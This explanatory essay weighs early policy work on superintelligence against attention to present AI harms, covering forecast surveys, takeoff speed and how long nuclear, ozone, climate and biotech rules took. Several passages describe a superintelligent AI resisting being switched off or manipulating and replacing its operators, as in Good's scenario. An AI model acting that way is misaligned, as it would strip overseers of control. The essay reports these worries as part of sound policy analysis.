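# Early policy work on superintelligence: whether a long head start would be enough, and the case for and against precaution

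## What is the dispute about, and how did it begin?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would far outperform humans in nearly every kind of mental work. Some people think governments should prepare for it long in advance, because the possible harm is so large that even a small chance of it justifies the effort. Others respond that the danger is speculative, and that attention to it takes resources from people whom AI harms today. The main arguments are much older, but the dispute reached a wide public in 2023, when hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a statement placing extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the journal *Nature* published an editorial on the opposite side.

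The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His earlier version, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, mentions scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and leaves open how a superintelligence would be built. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar. Most definitions describe a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) places superintelligence well above AGI. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, so a permanent tyranny might qualify. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, loss of privacy and injury to users.

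Those who expect a superintelligent system to be hard to govern begin with the gap in ability. Inspectors can close a chemical plant that breaks the rules. The British statistician I. J. Good doubted that anyone could switch off a cleverer machine so simply. In a passage from 1970 that Muehlhauser quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Good imagined the machine recommending its own operators, advising that they receive good pay, and then replacing them with robots. Nor would it need to hate anyone. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes a person about to flood a piece of land who finds an anthill in the way. The ants lose because the person is stronger and wants something else. The builders may be hard to govern too. Halting the work, OpenAI's leaders wrote, would take something like a global surveillance regime, because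 the cost falls every year and more groups keep joining in. (A company that sells AI has reasons of its own to find a halt impractical.)

Doubters dispute different steps in this argument. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said in a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, that he saw no realistic path from the software of the day to software that turns evil. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that a machine will have no drive to preserve itself unless somebody programs one in. Another objection, from a 2016 lecture at the University of Washington, is that many AI systems will be running at once and some of them can guard against the rest. Dan Weld, a professor at the same university, thinks the immediate danger depends less on intelligence than on how much a system can do unsupervised. In Conn's *Can We Properly Prepare for the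 Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (2017), Weld contrasts a trading program that lost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in forty-five minutes with AlphaGo, a much more intelligent program that plays the board game Go and could hurt nobody. The example shows that a stupid system with enough power is dangerous, but not what an intelligent one with the same power would do.

### The two arguments

The case for early action has three premises and a conclusion. After each premise stand the questions that test it.

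1. A superintelligent system could do harm on the largest scale, up to human extinction. *Does harm of that size justify action even if its probability is low?*
2. The probability of such harm is not zero. *What does precaution require when nobody knows the probability?*
3. People can do useful policy work now. *How long has it taken to govern other dangerous technologies? Would decades or centuries of preparation be enough? When is it better to wait for evidence?*
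4. Therefore policy work should begin now.

The counterargument has the same shape.

1. The risk from superintelligence is speculative. *How soon might superintelligence arrive, and how reliable are the forecasts?*
2. Money, expertise and political attention are limited. *Does attention to future risks in fact reduce attention to present ones?*
3. AI already does real harm. *Which harms do critics have in mind, and why do they think that talk of extinction crowds them out?*
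4. Therefore the resources belong with present harms.

Neither conclusion follows without further premises. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Conn interviewed, defends early action with nearly the argument above, saying that even a small probability weighs heavily once it is multiplied by all the people at risk. But a probability can be tiny and still be "not zero". The philosopher Patrick Lin objected in the same article that at odds of, say, 0.000001 per cent, the enormous harm would swamp the calculation whatever the facts. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on this danger, wanted attention to go where it is expected to be most useful, which can favour a smaller risk over a larger one. The argument then depends mostly on the premise that useful work can be done now, and the "now" needs its own defence, because if a team that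 started thirty years later would do just as well, the size of the harm is no reason to hurry.

The counterargument has gaps as well. A risk can be speculative, in that the evidence about it is thin, without being improbable. And two causes compete only if they draw on the same limited resources. The money involved was small at first. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the budgets of two institutes in the field at about $1 million a year each, plus $10 million from the entrepreneur Elon Musk for research grants. Press coverage and ministers' time are harder to measure, and the charge of distraction may be stronger there.

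All six premises could be true together, and some of the sceptics partly conceded this. Weld applauded research on AGI but worried that it distracted people from nearer dangers. Fortune (2016) reported that Ng told a conference he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one. OpenAI accepted a duty to mitigate the risks of existing AI but judged those risks comparable to those of other internet technologies. People who prioritise present harms would reject that assessment.

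The subject matter also overlaps. The University of Washington lecture called runaway machine intelligence "a dangerous distraction from real issues", but the real issues it listed included the difficulty of specifying a machine's goals and constraints, under the title "Sorcerer's Apprentice". Tegmark illustrates the same difficulty with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

### From Turing to Ng

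In May 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a twenty-minute talk on BBC radio, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951). Most of it concerns whether a computer could imitate a brain, but near the end he asked where people would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do. He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He compared it to the theoretical possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, which he said troubles nobody because we have lived with them for so long without their getting much cleverer. According to Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, a typical programme on that station drew about 90,000 listeners, and the series repeatedly reassured them that the work was not leading to "electronic brains", though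 Turing was something of an exception. Turing proposed no policy, and he supposed that people might keep the machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments, a remedy that Good later questioned.

In passages from 1965 reproduced on the website organism.earth, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, though later readers have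 tended to remember the paper as a warning.

Five years later, in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He argued, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, that even if the chance of an early arrival was small, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". He hoped people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. His premises were almost the same as those of the modern case for early action, but hardly anyone took up his argument.

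The argument reached a much larger audience in 2014, when a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine was in cinemas. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek used the occasion to publish *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent. They wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. If a superior alien civilisation announced that it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would hardly just tell it to call on arrival and promise to leave the lights on, yet the four thought the world was treating AI in more or less this way. They named four nonprofit institutes and complained that little serious research was being done elsewhere. The University of Cambridge (2014) described the article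 as a call for more research, and noted that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark sat on the advisory board of one of those institutes.

Early in 2015, Ng told Splinter's interviewer that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He was more worried about jobs. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) later reported his view that hype about evil AI served to whitewash job displacement, which was itself still largely a forecast.

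The interview contrasted Ng, who built AI for a living, with Musk and Hawking, who did not. This oversimplified the dispute, because Russell, who shared their concern, had co-written a well-known AI textbook. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* criticized the press for suggesting that no real expert was concerned.

### The alien message and the crowded planet

Both comparisons are vivid because they settle by stipulation what people actually dispute.

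| | Aliens due in a few decades | Overpopulation on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Near, and announced in advance | Hundreds of years away |
| Who is working towards it | The aliens, whatever people on Earth do | Nobody: there are no settlers yet |
| After arrival | Probably too late, since the visitors are more powerful | Settlers can deal with it as it grows |

Humanity has only forecasts about AI, and the early ones settled little, since Turing's was a thousand years and Good's was thirty-five. Ng was guessing too when he said maybe hundreds of years, maybe thousands, "I don't know". Asked about the next forty years, he replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. His evidence was that translation programs had read more text than any person could in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people do. That was a fair reason to doubt the methods of 2015,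 but not a basis for predicting when human-level AI would arrive.

The aliens come whatever anyone on Earth does, but AI arrives only if people build it, so they can also slow down, change the design, or study weaker systems first. The alien comparison leaves out these options, and some of them make preparation look more promising than it suggests. The Mars comparison misleads in the other direction. "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!" Ng wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*. Nobody sets out to overcrowd a planet, but companies such as DeepMind were already trying to build general AI, and DeepMind's founder had made an ethics board a condition of the company's sale to Google. Turing's pigs and rats offer a better test than either comparison, because a theoretical danger deserves neglect when nothing is bringing it closer.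 Computers, unlike pigs, were already getting cleverer in 1951.

The two pictures differ most in what happens afterwards. Crowding builds up over generations, so settlers would see it coming and could respond. People die of pollution in Ng's story, but the settlers stay in charge throughout. A superior civilisation would be more powerful than humanity from the first day. Which picture suits AI depends a good deal on how long takeoff lasts, takeoff being the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People would have time to correct mistakes if it took decades, but perhaps none if it took days.

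Each comparison also implies something about motives. Livio recalls in *Intelligent Machines* (2015) that Hawking had warned in 2010 that advanced aliens would probably destroy us, so the visitors in the 2014 article were hardly neutral, at least for him. Ng spoke of AI "turning evil" and doubted that researchers were on the path to sentience. Tegmark's anthill example requires only power and mismatched goals, not malice or sentience, and the Mars comparison is a weaker reply to that version of the worry.

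### Three separate claims

Much of the confusion comes from treating three separate claims as one: that superintelligence is far off, that it is unlikely ever to be dangerous, and that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. A person can hold any one of them and reject the others. Turing thought the danger might be centuries away but still said it could give us anxiety. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book on the subject, Brundage (2015) allowed that superintelligence might be decades away or more but thought serious research was worthwhile at once. A pessimist could believe that superintelligence is close and deadly, and that no policy can help. Ng claimed that it was far off and that nobody could do anything useful about it yet, but he never quite claimed that it would be safe, since he granted that some AI might turn evil one day.

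One argument against preparing for superintelligence is that it will never be dangerous, so there is nothing to prepare for. Another is that nobody can yet do useful work, so preparation should wait even if the danger is certain. The second argument depends largely on what counts as work. Ng was explaining what he could not usefully do as an engineer, but diplomats may have plenty to do even if engineers have no idea how to make a future machine safe. Good wanted an association, the four scientists of 2014 wanted research, and OpenAI in 2023 proposed an international authority, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate IAEA, to audit the most capable systems.

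Even if superintelligence is far off, that alone weakens the case for early action less than it seems to. It supports waiting only alongside an estimate of lead time, meaning the time a society needs to put working rules and institutions in place once it has recognised a danger. If superintelligence were a hundred years away and governing it took thirty, governments could wait seventy years and lose nothing, provided they knew both numbers. But if it were actually forty years away and they waited seventy, superintelligence would arrive thirty years before they began.

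## How soon might superintelligence arrive, and how reliable are the forecasts?

Published estimates of when advanced AI will arrive range from about a year away to beyond the year 3000. Few of them concern superintelligence itself. Forecasters usually try to date an earlier event, the first machine that matches or beats people at their work, and their definitions of that event differ enough to change the estimates by decades. Ten years ago, "decades or centuries" fairly summarized what AI researchers believed. By late 2026, one group of forecasters expected AI to take over AI research in 2027, while the typical expert on a large panel had recently given 2050 for a broader milestone.

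### Where "decades or centuries" came from

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2040 to 2050 and a nine in ten chance by 2075. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni complained that Bostrom's book on superintelligence leaned on surveys of this kind, and in 2016 he asked Fellows of the AAAI, a scientific society for AI, when superintelligence would arrive. Eighty of them, or 41 per cent, replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat.

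The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the poll had not asked about threats. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and he was still worried. The results also did not contradict the older survey, in which more than half the respondents had put an even chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. Bostrom thought that survey's dates were too early. Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but maintained that claims about AI risk should be backed by data.

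Dafoe and Russell were right about the inference, since a person can expect a danger to be forty years away and still consider it a danger. The poll also gave only a rough idea of dates, because its most popular answer covered both 2042 and 2500. None of the Fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right, as it had not arrived by late 2026.

Some experts of that period went further than Etzioni. A report from AI100, a body that studies the future of AI, dismissed superhuman robots as movie fiction and probably not even possible. Russell, who quotes the report in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, was surprised to hear this from AI researchers. Some people who wanted early work also expected a long wait. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) put human-level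 AI later than most AI scientists did, but argued for starting research anyway on the grounds that a good outcome would take several decades of work.

### Two questions about nearly the same machine

Three similar surveys, from 2016, 2022 and 2023, give a fuller picture of what AI researchers expected. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares them. The later two surveys went to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. 738 people took part in 2022 (17 per cent of those contacted) and 2,778 in 2023 (15 per cent). These response rates are low but normal for a large survey. The team paid participants, revealed little about the subject beforehand, and found no sign of a large bias in who replied.

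Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They call this high-level machine intelligence, a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's, which required machines to do most professions as well as a typical human. They asked other respondents when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which they call full automation of labour. They told both groups to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and read off the year in which the average reached 50 per cent.

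| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task can do every, or nearly every, occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the difference, but they point to two features of the questionnaire. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after a series of questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after respondents had to think of a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about such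 a job may well have led them to give later dates.

Subtler changes to the question also affected the forecasts. The answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years when the team gave respondents probabilities and asked for years, but within 34 years when it gave them years and asked for probabilities.

Whether researchers seemed to expect a wait of decades or centuries depended partly on which survey question a reader saw. In Nautilus, the philosopher Toby Ord took the 2016 figure for tasks to mean that experts thought AGI more likely than not within a century. He could have concluded the opposite from the figure for occupations, which was 120 years.

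In the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the date for tasks came 13 years closer and the date for occupations 48 years closer. Over the previous six years, the first had moved by one year and the second had moved 28 years later. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but respondents from the original ones held much the same views as the rest, so the change of sample does not explain the jump. Expectations for 32 narrower abilities, such as folding laundry, moved by only one year on average. Researchers revised their distant forecasts far more than their near-term ones, which suggests that the distant dates never had much basis.

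AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the questions about tasks and occupations, and quoting a range. Combined this way, researchers' answers gave a 20 per cent chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

### The position in late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 poll of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Panellists estimated when most of the panel would agree that an AI system on the market outperformed the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system had to do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human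 labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this would happen before 2100 and, assuming it did, named 2050. Superforecasters gave the same chance and named 2047.

The condition "supposing it did" is easy to overlook. Taken at face value, the experts' medians imply roughly a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence by 2039, a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and an even chance only in the later 2050s.

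Company leaders give much earlier dates. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the DeepMind founder expects AGI, which he defines as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years. His definition has no price limit and does not require a panel to agree, which might account for a few years of the difference, but hardly for twenty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the same panel's earlier forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

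The detailed forecast with the shortest timeline is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It predicts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means AI that a company would rather rely on alone for research than the best human team without AI. The paper also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI itself. METR would not be surprised if the true rate of progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

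That is a large conclusion to draw from one estimate about one company. In August the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had shortened its dates only slightly, and even its most aggressive model put the chance of this much AI-driven acceleration by November at less than 4 per cent. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors. Still, several simpler extrapolations in the same post, including one that assumes no further speed-up, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

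*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and checked by staff, sorts sceptics by what they doubt. LeCun argues that language models lack a model of the world and cannot plan, so human-level AI needs a different design. In 2024 he said it would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer. In 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spoke of a decade. Economic sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor may accept that capable machines will come soon, but expect the economy to change slowly. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity across the sector took two to four decades to rise. Forecasts of AGI by 2030 and of little effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both come true.

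Few people in this group still give estimates as long as Ng's "hundreds of years, maybe thousands." In 2015, someone who said "a decade" would have sounded like an enthusiast.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Governments can't use these dates to estimate when superintelligence will arrive unless they also have some idea of how long takeoff will last. The argument for a fast takeoff is a modern version of Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do most AI research and a company can run far more of them than it could hire human researchers.

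Bostrom's scale for the transition to superintelligence runs from minutes or days to decades or centuries. Sarma and colleagues explain that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety research, argued in 2018 for a gradual transition. He expected AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, so the world would see each stage. Even this would be quick by historical standards, since world output would double in four years before it ever doubled in one. Others think the feedback from AI speeding up AI research could compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps inside one laboratory before outsiders noticed. A more cautious camp expects shortages of hardware, data or ideas to slow progress, leaving a decade or more between the full automation of research and superintelligence.

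The researchers in the 2023 survey thought a fast transition from high-level machine intelligence to superintelligence was possible but less likely than a slower one. Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and within thirty years. The median answers were 10 per cent and 60 per cent.

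Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2040. If takeoff then lasts twenty years, governments have until 2060 to write rules, and can study increasingly powerful systems in the meantime. If it lasts a few months, they effectively have until 2040. METR's estimate is relevant because it describes AI speeding up research before it can replace the researchers, much as Christiano predicted. But takeoff could still finish quickly after a visible start. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence is about a year away, provided that better software alone can keep the feedback going.

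### Forecasts that failed in both directions

On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, as Dafoe and Russell recount, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and detailed designs for reactors and weapons followed within a few years. The story shows how a confident denial can fail. Rutherford knew the physics of his day, but the missing piece was an idea, and nobody could have predicted its arrival from a trend. The story is not evidence that experts usually expect breakthroughs later than they come, since people tell it because Rutherford was wrong.

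People who predict that a technology will arrive by a certain date have the same difficulty. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 was off by more years than Rutherford's denial. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about AI, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. Forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they made the prediction.

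If that habit explained the current forecasts, the expected date would get about a year later every year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, it has instead moved earlier, from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though that forecast is for a milestone easier to reach than most definitions of AGI.

Recent short-range forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts, including his own, with eighteen months of results. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. Researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to write a bestselling novel twenty years before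 it produced publishable theorems.

Experts also underestimated progress in programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's median expert expected the best system to score 14 per cent in 2026 on a set of hard coding problems. Todd puts the actual score at 53 per cent by the end of 2025. Superforecasters underestimated progress most. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen months.

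This record gives some reason to move the panel's date of 2050 earlier, though not by any definite amount. Many of the misses happened because forecasters did not trust the faster trend after 2024 to last, so they are closer to one surprise than to a dozen. The misses also concern performance on tests, not economic effects. Most forecasters expected little effect on output and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Company leaders have a decent recent record, but they have an interest in early dates, which attract investment, and nobody has a record on AGI itself because it has not happened.

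### Using a wide spread of dates

Sarma and colleagues trust the direction in which forecasts have moved much more than any particular year. Expert opinion no longer supports policy that expects AGI to take centuries, since the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance of a very demanding form of it before 2100. Nor does it support treating 2050 as a deadline, because the same expert's figures leave a substantial chance that this form of AGI arrives well before then and a 20 per cent chance that it does not arrive by 2100.

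Which part of the range of forecast dates matters depends on the decision. Rules that must be in place before a dangerous system exists have to be planned around the early dates, even if those dates are less likely than not. Retraining programmes can be adjusted as the labour market changes, which will probably happen later than the changes in technology. A forecast is therefore of little use to a minister until the forecaster has said which event it concerns and what probability is attached to the date.

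Sarma and colleagues also suggest agreeing in advance on signs that would show the longer forecasts to be wrong, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or the automation of more than half of AI research. Such signs let a government that doubts the short forecasts prepare without committing itself to them, but they help only if there is time left to act. If Lifland and colleagues are right, more than half of AI research will be automated no later than 2027.

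## How long has it taken to govern other dangerous technologies?

Governments have taken from a few years to several decades to put working rules in place for a new danger, and with climate change they have not finished. American biologists had safety rules for gene splicing three years after the experiments that first worried them. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect twenty-five years after Hiroshima. Twenty years' warning would be ample for a danger like gene splicing but too little for one like the bomb. Lead times for AI have varied so far. The European Union proposed its AI law in 2021 and will apply the last main part in 2028, while the White House and six companies agreed on voluntary promises in 2026 and set dates for them within ten weeks.

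### Five dangers and their dates

The dates below start from when scientists first publicly described each danger. National and international rules have separate columns because a country can often act years before it persuades others to join.

| Danger | Recognised | First serious proposal | First binding national rule | First binding international limit | Evidence that the rules worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
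| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1946 (Baruch Plan) | 1946 (US Atomic Energy Act) | 1963 (partial test ban), 1970 (Non-Proliferation Treaty) | Fallout fell in the later 1960s; fewer countries got the bomb than governments had feared |
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1974 (call to end CFC sprays) | 1978 (US and Swedish bans on most CFC sprays) | 1989 (Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987) | Chlorine from these gases in the lower atmosphere peaked around 1994 |
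| Climate change | 1896 (first calculation), 1979 (US expert panel) | 1988 (Toronto target) | 1990 (Finnish carbon tax) | 2005 (Kyoto Protocol, agreed in 1997) | Not yet: world emissions have kept rising |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1974 (moratorium) | 1976 (US guidelines for funded laboratories) | None comparable | No known outbreak, but the danger was probably small |
| Asteroid impact | 1980 | 1992 (telescope survey) | 2005 (US search mandate) | None | 2011 (most large asteroids found), 2022 (DART test) |

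In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier appointed by President Truman, proposed to the United Nations an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mining onwards. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the veto kept. Neither side trusted the other enough to go first, and the plan had effectively failed by the end of the year. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. In the United States, Congress had needed only a year to put nuclear materials under a civilian commission.

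The agreements governments eventually reached were much narrower. In 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under it, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspectors, and the five that had them promised to negotiate disarmament. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that as many as twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The treaty deserves some of the credit, as does American protection of allies such as West Germany and Japan. However, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared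 sites.

Efforts to protect the ozone layer went better. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs, the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Within months they called for an end to CFC sprays. American and Swedish bans in 1978 reduced the use of CFCs in sprays, but demand for refrigerants, foams and solvents kept growing, and world CFC output was rising again when British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, in Montreal, governments agreed to halve CFC production by the end of the century and to revisit the targets as the science improved. By 1992 they had agreed to a complete phase-out, due in rich countries by 1996. The Antarctic ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition in about 2066, 92 years after Molina and Rowland's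 warning.

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees. He did not regard this as a danger, and later wrote that colder countries could look forward to a better climate. A fairer starting point for timing the policy response is 1979, when an American expert panel confirmed that substantial warming was likely. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 that gave rich countries an emissions goal but no binding limit, and later agreed binding limits for those countries at Kyoto. At Paris in 2015 nearly every country agreed to set its own target and report on it, with no legal duty to reach it. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were roughly 60 per cent higher in 2024 than in 1990. Projected warming for 2100 has fallen from nearly four degrees to under three. The Paris agreement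 may have contributed, but cheap solar power accounts for part of the fall.

The biologists were much quicker. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put foreign genes into bacteria, which copied them, and colleagues worried that a gut bacterium carrying the genes of a tumour virus might escape. The following year a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows they did. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that containment should match the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while risky ones needed sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the American work, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. It began loosening them within a few years, after the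 feared accidents had not happened, and the rules may have protected people from very little.

Asteroid defence took four decades even though it needed nobody's consent. A team led by the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter proposed in 1980 that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. A NASA working group designed a telescope survey in 1992. In 1998, four years after a comet struck Jupiter, NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within ten years, but it took about thirteen. Congress also set a harder target in law, 90 per cent of those wider than 140 metres by 2020, and NASA had found around 40 per cent by then. In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft hit a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by 32 minutes, far more than the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

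### Why some cases went faster, and which of the reasons apply to AI

For nuclear weapons, ozone and recombinant DNA, somebody had a serious proposal ready within about a year. The delay came afterwards, while the people who could refuse it decided whether to agree. Drafting a plan early therefore does not, on its own, much shorten the time it takes to govern a technology. The Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons was early and detailed, but it failed because of disagreement over who should disarm first.

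Agreement comes more easily when few parties have to agree. A modest number of chemical companies made the world's CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Most of the early gene splicers depended on a handful of public funders. Burning coal and oil involves almost everyone alive. AI partly resembles the CFC case, because six companies were enough for the White House's accord. But all six are American, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) points to the Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba as a sign that the race is now between states as well as companies. The number of producers could also grow if the cost of building a given system keeps falling, as OpenAI's leaders expected in 2023. A rule that six companies can carry out today may then need the consent of many more.

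How much producers stand to lose also matters. Makers of spray cans could switch to other propellants or to pumps, often at a saving, and DuPont expected to sell replacements to the same customers once everybody had to buy them. Oil companies had no comparable substitute to sell. Climate policy became easier during the 2010s, when the price of solar panels fell by around 90 per cent. Whether AI has a cheap substitute depends on what governments want to restrict. A company barred from selling one kind of chatbot can sell another, but a ban on building superintelligence would take away the product in which its investors may see most of the future profit. Narrower systems that design drugs or write software might replace a good deal of that profit.

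Governments act faster when they can see damage. The test ban followed a crisis that nearly became a war, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol after the discovery of the ozone hole, while scientists were still investigating its cause. AI fits this pattern for harms that people can already see. In its 2026 amendments to the AI Act, the EU banned AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The Commission had proposed the package in November 2025 and the ban took effect in December 2026, so it took little more than a year at most. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was under similar pressure when he called for international rules on 30 November 2026, just after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions' computers that he thought AI tools had probably aided. Superintelligence cannot cause visible harm until it exists, so governments would have to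 take the warning from weaker systems. Whether they will depends on how similar the dangers look.

Verification may be the hardest condition to meet. Anyone with the right instruments can sample the air for CFCs, and in 2018 scientists noticed that somebody was making a banned one again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell soon afterwards. A large data centre is also hard to hide, so inspectors could plausibly check how much computing power a company uses. They would find it much harder to check whether the resulting system is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global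 action* (2026). A treaty limiting computing power could thus resemble the test ban, which covered only what inspectors could see.

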